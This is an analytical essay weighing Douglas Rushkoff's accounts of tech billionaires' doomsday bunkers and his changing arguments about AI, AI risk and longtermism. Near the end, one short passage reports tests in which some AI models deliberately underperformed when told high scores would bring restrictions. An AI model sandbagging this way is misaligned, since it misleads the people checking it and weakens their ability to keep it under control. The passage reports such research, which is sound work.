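If a reporter confirmed every detail of the meeting, that would prove that at least five rich men were worried about a collapse in 2017 and had thought about how to control their guards. It would not show how common such men are among the rich, because these men came together around a shared interest and are not a representative sample.

People have used the story to support claims that go well beyond what the five men said. Naked Capitalism's *Tech Billionaires Are Actually Dumber Than You Think* (2022) says that "many" tech billionaires "are quietly plotting their own survival against our demise", then turns immediately to Rushkoff. Rushkoff himself infers even more, because the insulation equation requires men who know that their businesses do harm and hope to use the profits to escape it. None of the five says anything like this in any of his versions. They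 ask how to survive a disaster, and Rushkoff adds the idea that they are causing it. His 2025 article gives the example of an owner whose social media company drives people crazy and breaks democracy, and who then builds a fortified island, but nothing he has said about the five suggests that any of them owned such a company.

Rushkoff's interviewer in Next Big Idea Club's *How the Mega-Rich Plan to Outsmart Doomsday* offered another explanation for the bunkers. He suspected that billionaires are more paranoid than other people because wealth isolates them, but he added that many made their fortunes designing complex, interconnected computer systems and so know how fragile such systems can be. If so, they may build bunkers because of what their work taught them, without feeling guilty or despising anyone. The bunker story doesn't show which explanation is right, because Rushkoff reports which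 disasters the men feared but not whether they thought their own businesses were helping to cause them.

### Evidence from elsewhere

Several named people have done, or tried to do, what the five men were discussing. The best-documented case is that of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. His 1,400-acre compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai will cost an estimated $270 million, according to RTÉ, and includes a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter with its own energy and food supplies. Stacy (2026), in *The Bunker Class*, a personal newsletter, attributes these details, and that of a concrete-filled metal door, to planning documents that *Wired* obtained. Zuckerberg calls the shelter "little" and says it isn't a doomsday bunker.

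Peter Thiel has citizenship and land in New Zealand, but not permission to build the complex he planned there. RTÉ reports that he became a citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days in the country, although the rules normally require years of residence. He told Sam Altman of a plan to fly there if society broke down. He later applied to build a large complex into the hills of the South Island, but the authorities rejected it because it would spoil the landscape. Rushkoff nonetheless wrote in 2022 of Thiel escaping "to his New Zealand compound", and CleanTechnica described a $30 million underground one.

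*Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) quotes Altman telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had "guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water", Israeli gas masks and a patch of land in Big Sur that he could fly to. He also said he tried not to think about it too much. This is better evidence than the bunker story because he is named, the quotation is direct and it predates the meeting. It is also less dramatic, since plenty of American preppers own the same things, apart from the land and the means of flying there. Harrison Dupré also cites a remark that the journalist Karen Hao attributes to Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company would build a bunker before releasing AGI, though nobody has reported that it did.

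There seem to be no sound figures for how common such preparations are among the very rich. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told *The New Yorker* that "fifty-plus percent" of his Silicon Valley billionaire peers had some kind of "apocalypse insurance", as Stacy recounts. Hoffman knows these people, but he was guessing, and it is hard to say what he was counting because he compared the decision to buying a vacation home. Rushkoff said on the radio station KCRW that the super-rich invest roughly 20 percent of their assets in a "Plan B", but he gave no source either. RTÉ reports that the Swiss firm Oppidum fits out bunkers for between $10 million and $100 million, but these are asking prices and don't show how many people have paid them.

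The only large survey figure covers the general public. FEMA, the US disaster agency, estimated that 20 million Americans consider themselves preppers, though RTÉ notes that in a country with so many hurricanes and wildfires this need not mean they expect the world to end. The figure complicates Rushkoff's argument, because even if American billionaires prepared for disaster only as often as other Americans, dozens of them would be doing it, several times the number at his table. To show that tech wealth breeds the wish to escape, he would need evidence that the rich prepare more than other people do, or for different reasons. High spending doesn't settle the question. As RTÉ points out, $270 million matters less to Zuckerberg than a garden shed does to most people, and someone so rich has to consider kidnappers whether or not society collapses.

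Critics are right that the bunker story relies on Rushkoff's own account of one meeting, but independent evidence also shows that rich men are preparing for disaster. That evidence doesn't include the men's candor about their guards, which made his story famous.

### The term and the story

Rushkoff tried early to steer attention away from the bunkers. Five days before the book came out, he wrote in *Going Meta* (Rushkoff, 2022) that the bunkers were its "starting point" and that the book was much more concerned with virtual escape of the kind Zuckerberg imagines. The attempt failed, and he was partly to blame. He put the meeting on the first page, his publisher put it in the first line of the description, and he retold the story near the top of the article in which he complained about being asked for it.

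The complaint is also a little exaggerated. When Bell and Chaplin interviewed Rushkoff for the *Columbia Journalism Review* a month later, they did not mention the five men in their introduction, and they asked what the early days of web publishing could teach journalists now. *Internet-Pionier Rushkoff* (Geets, 2026), an interview in the Austrian magazine *profil*, opens with Thiel and tech billionaires who want to become gods.

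The term "The Mindset" has spread less widely. It appears in the title of a Plutopia podcast episode and in a *Blätter* headline, but Rushkoff was the guest on the episode and wrote the article. Writers who use the term as a concept of their own, outside a review or an interview, are hard to find. This is partly because "mindset" is such an ordinary word that borrowings are hard to identify. RTÉ, for example, writes of a fragility in "the mega-rich mindset" without attributing the phrase to Rushkoff, and may have arrived at it independently.

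Rushkoff's influence is most likely to appear in the work of Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor. In *The rise of end times fascism*, a long essay in *The Guardian*, Klein and Taylor (2025) argue that the most powerful people in the world are preparing for an end "they themselves are frenetically accelerating". This resembles Rushkoff's image of a car outrunning its own exhaust. Klein knew his work, having praised his book on its cover as "a devastating portrait" of big tech's logic, but the essay does not name him. When Klein and Taylor discuss bunkers, they point instead to a *New Yorker* investigation of doomsday preparation among the super-rich from the start of Trump's first term, well before Rushkoff published anything on the subject.

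They quote *Left Behind*, a 2019 paper by the communication scholars Roberts and Hogan, on the idea of an elite longing for the end. Roberts and Hogan don't list Rushkoff among their sources either, but they reach a conclusion much like his by studying projects such as SpaceX, Apple's ring-shaped headquarters and Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona that an oil billionaire paid for in the 1990s. They read these projects as a secular version of the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven while everyone else stays behind. Some of this is a stretch, since an office with its own power supply is not an escape from Earth. But readers can at least check the projects they describe, unlike Rushkoff's meeting with unnamed men.

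Klein and Taylor also extend the argument beyond Rushkoff's book, focusing less on private shelters than on the "bunkered nation", a state that seals its borders, expels the unwanted and seizes the resources it expects to need. They explain why people who could never afford a bunker might support such a state. Their book on the subject has a similar theme. On *End Times Fascism*, a page on her website, Klein describes the ideology as that of people who "strive to make the world unlivable" and then try to protect themselves from the results. This clearly resembles the insulation equation, but it would be wrong to credit Rushkoff without a citation because many critics of the very rich were thinking along these lines at the same time.

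Rushkoff's debt to Klein is easier to show. In *The Intentional Collapse*, which appeared six months after the *Guardian* essay, he names Klein and her idea of "disaster capitalism", the way businesses profit from catastrophes. He argues that the American elite has gone further and decided to create catastrophes, a process he compares to a "controlled demolition". In his account, tariffs bankrupt farmers so that private equity firms can buy the land, mass dismissals of government workers bring down the businesses that served them, and bankrupt states will end up selling their ports and highways to investors.

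Rushkoff still uses the five men in his argument, but for a different purpose. In 2022 they were laughable because they felt powerless over the future despite all their money. He now uses the same despair to explain why, in his view, the powerful are wrecking the country on purpose. They expect it to collapse anyway and want to own what remains. The two ideas can be reconciled, but the second needs far more evidence than the first. Farm bankruptcies and shuttered agencies would result from a foolish policy as well as from a deliberate plan, so they don't show what anyone intended. Rushkoff's evidence for intent is mostly his reading of the elite's beliefs, supported by unnamed private conferences where, he says, financiers discuss rising seas as a business opportunity. Planning to profit from a disaster is ugly, but it isn't evidence of a plan to cause one.

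Rushkoff's account of the Event also changed. His 2018 list of disasters did not include AI, but in 2025 he described what the men had feared as "some fantasy of an AI-spawned zombie apocalypse".

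## Rushkoff's argument applied to AI, 2022 to 2026

*Survival of the Richest*, published twelve weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, already discussed AI. In a passage quoted in The Conversation's review, Rushkoff writes that whether AI ever reaches human or superhuman ability "may matter less right now than AI's grip over the tech elite". He leaves open whether the machines will be dangerous, and proposes to study the obsession first for what it reveals about the Mindset. His examples include Reid Hoffman and the investor Mark Cuban. According to the same review, they feared that workers who lost their jobs to AI would form mobs and attack billionaires, but they weren't worried about the workers' ruined lives.

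That position was modest and easy to defend. Rushkoff has since said much more about AI, and some of it is hard to reconcile with the rest.

### Afraid of the machines

In the week before his book was published, Rushkoff wrote that tech billionaires are "deathly afraid" of AI because they think it could "go meta" on them, as they had on everyone else. One had asked that his own comments on AI stay off the record, in case a future AI read the book and identified him as an enemy. In May 2023 he told *The Guardian* that billionaires fear AIs will treat them as they have treated other people.

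Two years later, in *Is AI the next Dumbwaiter?*, Rushkoff (2025) gave a fuller example. He recalls a retreat where the co-founder of a social media app warned him that AIs might one day punish him for criticizing them. The man had removed anything negative about AI from his own public comments and kept the subject out of his email. His jaw dropped when Rushkoff asked whether a clever AI wouldn't notice the omissions and infer the reason.

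The story has the same weakness as the bunker story. Rushkoff does not name the founder, and the explanation of the man's motive is Rushkoff's own. He says the founder feared punishment for negative remarks and expects AI to do to him what his industry has done to its users.

But Rushkoff then writes that the founder "may be right". Today's AI systems learn from the data and methods of companies that treat people as "psychologies to control and exploit", and he thinks the results could be ugly if AIs build on that. This argument about how AI could become dangerous makes it difficult to call the founder's fear a fantasy, and it is close to his point in *Team Human* about programs that pursue whatever goal their builders set.

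Rushkoff has also offered a different explanation. Around June 2023, in a monologue called "AI Panic = AI Hype", he discussed why the warnings from tech leaders "feel more like a coordinated money grab", according to the notes to *Gary Marcus*, an episode of his podcast Team Human. The two explanations are compatible, since a frightened man can also see a business opportunity. But they predict different behavior, because someone who is only selling has no reason to censor his own email. Rushkoff would need to show which leaders are frightened and which are selling.

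### Hidden labor

Rushkoff's enthusiasm for AI has come and gone. In *Douglas Rushkoff Doesn't Want to Talk About AI*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Machines Like Us, he suggested, half joking, that he would rather discuss the reboot of the TV series *Dexter*. He ranked AI with radio and television, well below fire or electricity. Later he became cautiously hopeful and told the interview program Keen On America that AI might be "the first native app for the internet". He admits in the 2025 essay that ChatGPT terrifies him one day and leaves him indifferent the next.

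The same essay applies his dumbwaiter argument to AI. A chatbot's answer seems to appear without human effort, but people mined the metals in the chips and labeled the training data. Rushkoff supposes that for every mortgage actuary who loses his job to AI there are "probably six kids in the Congo" mining at gunpoint, and for every graphic designer, ten women tagging data in a basement in the Philippines. He gives no source for either ratio. The ratios matter because he claims that AI moves labor down the chain more than it replaces it. If they were right, AI would be creating far more jobs than it destroyed, and nearly all the new jobs would be terrible.

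He also argues that the executives who want to build AI fastest are reactionaries, trying to protect their monopolies before anyone else learns to use it. In *AI as Dumb Waiter 2.0*, a later conversation on the Keen program, he proposed slowing down to allow wider access to the technology and greener ways of running it. Slowing down is also one of the main demands of many people who fear an AI catastrophe, though their reasons differ from his.

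### Bunkers and promises

In January 2026, the news site *Decrypt* reported Rushkoff's claim that the tech elite's bunkers show AI's promoters do not believe their own promises. MEXC's *Douglas Rushkoff Criticizes AI Utopianism's Economic Motivations* (2026) dates the remarks to 17 January. Two months earlier, in *The Joy of Becoming Worthless…except to each other*, Rushkoff (2025) had repeated his claim that the very rich expect a collapse and are grabbing money and land before it comes. He reasons that people who believed in AI's coming abundance would have no need to do that.

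*Decrypt* carried three other views. David Bray of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, rejected the charge that the industry is knowingly concealing something but granted that AI has hidden costs. Vasant Dhar, who teaches at New York University's business school, expected uneven outcomes. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the labor-data firm Revelio Labs, reported falling demand for entry-level work.

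Bray's distinction is the most useful of these. Harm to workers can be hidden from customers without anyone intending to deceive them, so the objection weakens Rushkoff's argument about insincerity but not his argument about miners and data taggers. Simon's evidence suggests that young workers may be losing wages to AI before they see any abundance, but it isn't evidence of what executives privately believe. It is also awkward for Rushkoff, who says in the dumbwaiter essay that he answered a CNN question about the unemployment problem with "what about the unemployment solution?" He explained that people want money and a part in society more than they want jobs. That may be true, but entry-level workers lose their wages now, and nobody has yet arranged another way for them to get money and a part in society.

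A bunker is weak evidence that an AI executive doubts his own promises, because it may be insurance, a comparison a Slashdot commenter made in 2018. Suppose an executive thinks AI has a 95 percent chance of bringing abundance and a 5 percent chance of bringing chaos. He can sincerely promise abundance and still spend a thousandth of his fortune on a shelter. The shelter would contradict him only if he had promised that nothing could go wrong. Harrison Dupré also points out that Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever have both voiced their fears, so not all of AI's leaders have hidden them.

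### "The new face on crypto"

Rushkoff made his harshest statement on 22 September 2026 in *Money is a Forever Chemical, AI is Forever Slop*, where he called AI "just the new face on crypto" (Rushkoff, 2026). He argues that cryptocurrency was a pretext for building servers and selling Nvidia's chips, and that when it crashed, the industry needed a new pretext and found AI, "even without a demonstrated function". He also notes that both businesses count in "tokens".

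The last point is a pun on "token". A crypto token is an asset that people trade, while a language model's token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Rushkoff partly concedes this when he says "the metaphor holds". The history is also doubtful, because bitcoin miners have long used specialized chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

His own experience contradicts the claim about function. In April 2026, Rushkoff described rebuilding his website with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which sorted several thousand articles, interviews and recordings into searchable archives. He had expected the job to take perhaps a month, but it took about five hours and used just under five dollars' worth of tokens. He found it "hard to take an absolutist stance" after that. He multiplied the bill by four to allow for subsidies and concluded that the energy could not have cost more than about twenty dollars.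 This calculation relies on the price shown to the customer, which he had warned readers not to trust, and leaves out the miners and taggers he wrote about in the dumbwaiter essay, although he mentions unseen labor elsewhere in the April piece.

In the dumbwaiter essay, Rushkoff wrote that language models are "quite literally reverting everything to the mean", because each prompt returns the most probable completion. In July 2025, within weeks of that essay, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which is enough for a gold medal. The problems are new each year and require full proofs, so a system can't solve them by averaging what people have already written. More than a year after this result, Rushkoff wrote that AI had arrived without a demonstrated function.

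Rushkoff may mean only that investors put money into AI before people had found uses for it. That is a reasonable worry about finance, since investors can overspend on something useful, but it doesn't support the idea that there is nothing to AI beyond the chips.

### Motive and danger

An AI safety researcher might object that Rushkoff treats a possible catastrophe as a fantasy of the rich. No critic appears to have made this objection against him by name, so it is best taken as an objection to a type of argument he sometimes uses. The argument conflates three claims: that some AI leaders are afraid, that their fear serves their interests, and that the danger is unreal. The first two can be true even if the third is false, just as companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire even though fire is a real danger.

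Sutskever's bunker is a good test of this. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which Harrison Dupré cites, he told colleagues at OpenAI, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The remark is second-hand and may have been partly a joke. If he meant it, he was afraid of something. His fear may also serve his interests, since he now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence, and a reputation for taking the danger seriously probably helps it raise money. Neither his fear nor his interests show that AGI is safe, and the fear of someone who led the research is, if anything, slight evidence that it isn't.

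The remark doesn't fit Rushkoff's charge of insincerity either, because Sutskever evidently believed AGI would arrive if he planned a bunker for it. In Hao's account, he thought governments would want such a powerful technology and that its scientists would need protection. A bunker might help with that, but it would be little use against the superintelligence safety researchers fear. It is also unclear whether Altman's stockpile is meant for an AI catastrophe. Harrison Dupré presents it as preparation for "AI-inflicted armageddon", but it includes potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from nuclear fallout.

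Rushkoff seldom states the third claim outright. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) is a clearer example. It compares warnings about AI with religious prophecies of the end of the world. Both begin with a fallen world and pass through prophecy and tribulation to utopia. Thelot concludes from this likeness that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". This doesn't follow, because a story with the same structure can describe a real danger. In Thelot's own illustration, scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, and asteroids do hit the Earth.

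Rushkoff's recent writing fits the pattern rather well, though Thelot does not cite him. In "Embracing Apocalypse", published in September 2026, he accepts "the inevitability of collapse" and hopes that a civilization of mutual care will follow. By his own account, in 2017 he had urged five men to try to prevent collapse, but they thought it was too late. He may be right to have changed his mind, and fitting the pattern doesn't prove him right or wrong.

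AI's promoters can also argue from motive. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Rushkoff's July 2026 essay, *Summer of Ludd and the New Presentist Activism*, by contrast, calls longtermism "the philosophical engine of AI acceleration". Longtermism is the view, common among effective altruists, that protecting people far in the future is a leading moral priority. Both men ask who benefits, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether the movement hinders or advances AI.

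Sacks describes longtermism's stated aims more accurately than Rushkoff does. Even Karpf, a critic of the philosophy, describes longtermists in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* as wanting to prevent extinction, especially by hostile AI. Rushkoff partly answers this by arguing that tech executives "adopted and distorted" these ideas to excuse whatever they were already doing. His best example is Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy and publicly argues that the only choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. But Mechanize's argument appeals to inevitability, which doesn't depend on longtermism.

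Other critics of AI ideology have borrowed Rushkoff's story. *How ‘Longtermism’ Is Helping the Tech Elite Justify Ruining the World* (Naraharisetty, 2022) opens with his image of a car outrunning its own exhaust and argues that his meeting with five men reveals that tech elites "genuinely know what's coming". The men's questions about shelters are too little evidence for that claim, which also treats their expectations as knowledge rather than fantasy.

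### Who worries about AI

The fear extends beyond an elite. Chapman University's *AI and the Future of Society and Economy* (2025) cites a 2023 poll in which roughly three in five Americans saw AI as a direct threat to civilization. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 AP-NORC poll (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). They may be thinking of jobs or schools rather than extinction, so the second poll is only indirect evidence of fear about extinction.

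For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Very few AI researchers are rich enough to buy an island to escape to, although many depend on the industry for their salaries, and they could be wrong about the risk.

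Some of the richest people in technology aren't worried about AI causing human extinction. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely writes that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google then worth about $120 billion, reportedly called efforts to prevent it "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Lovely also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, who said that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Rushkoff began *Team Human* to oppose this attitude. He and the people who fear AI risk agree that humanity should not give way to its machines.

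As for "fantasy", researchers have already observed some of the behavior that worries people. In controlled tests, some AI models have deliberately underperformed, for instance when the test materials indicated that a high score would lead to restrictions on them. Researchers designed those tests to provoke such behavior, and it is far from catastrophic. But a system that covertly underperforms when people are checking it is a problem for anyone trying to keep AI under control.

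### Rushkoff's best defense

Rushkoff could reply that he is describing motives and present harms, and has never tried to estimate the chance of extinction. Much of his record supports this. In June 2026 he denied being against AI and said he was happy to let it organize files, but not write a novel or a love letter. In *Douglas Rushkoff Interview*, he recommends limited, specialized tools over an "everything machine". He also discussed AI and human extinction with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Will AI Kill Us for the Lulz?*, an episode of his podcast Team Human. Hosting Soares doesn't mean Rushkoff agrees with him, but it suggests he doesn't consider the subject pure fantasy.

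Rushkoff is most convincing when he describes harm that has already happened. In the June essay, he recounts how a writer interviewed him for a book about truth in the age of AI, then sent him a chapter full of quotations he didn't recognize. Rushkoff had the audio transcribed, searched for the quotations and found nothing close. The writer had used ChatGPT, and *The New York Times* later reported on the book's invented quotations after others complained. Unlike the bunker story, this account is supported by a recording and other witnesses.

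In April Rushkoff pointed out that Larry Ellison, the founder of the database company Oracle, told investors in 2024 that constant AI surveillance would keep citizens "on their best behavior". Rushkoff concluded that he feared a rogue AI less than a rogue president or a dozen rogue billionaires using AI. Many people who take AI risk seriously could agree. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes a compatible position. It concentrates on current harms and criticizes longtermism, but accepts in its *Position Paper* that long-term risks also deserve attention. Karpf reasonably complains that a focus on extinction gives people an excuse to ignore inequality and racism.

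The defense is weakest for the July essay, where Rushkoff makes the focus on present harm a moral principle. He sides with Albert Camus against sacrificing living people for a better future, the issue over which Camus broke with Jean-Paul Sartre in 1952. Rushkoff cites "a 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity" as an example of the calculations he distrusts, but doesn't argue that the figure is wrong. He adds that any competent ethicist could dismantle longtermism "in an afternoon". He had been invited to debate William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher most closely associated with longtermism, but couldn't justify the time and travel.

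Camus's principle is a strong objection to taking people's water or wages today for the sake of trillions of hypothetical descendants. But it doesn't apply to worrying about AI risk, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now.
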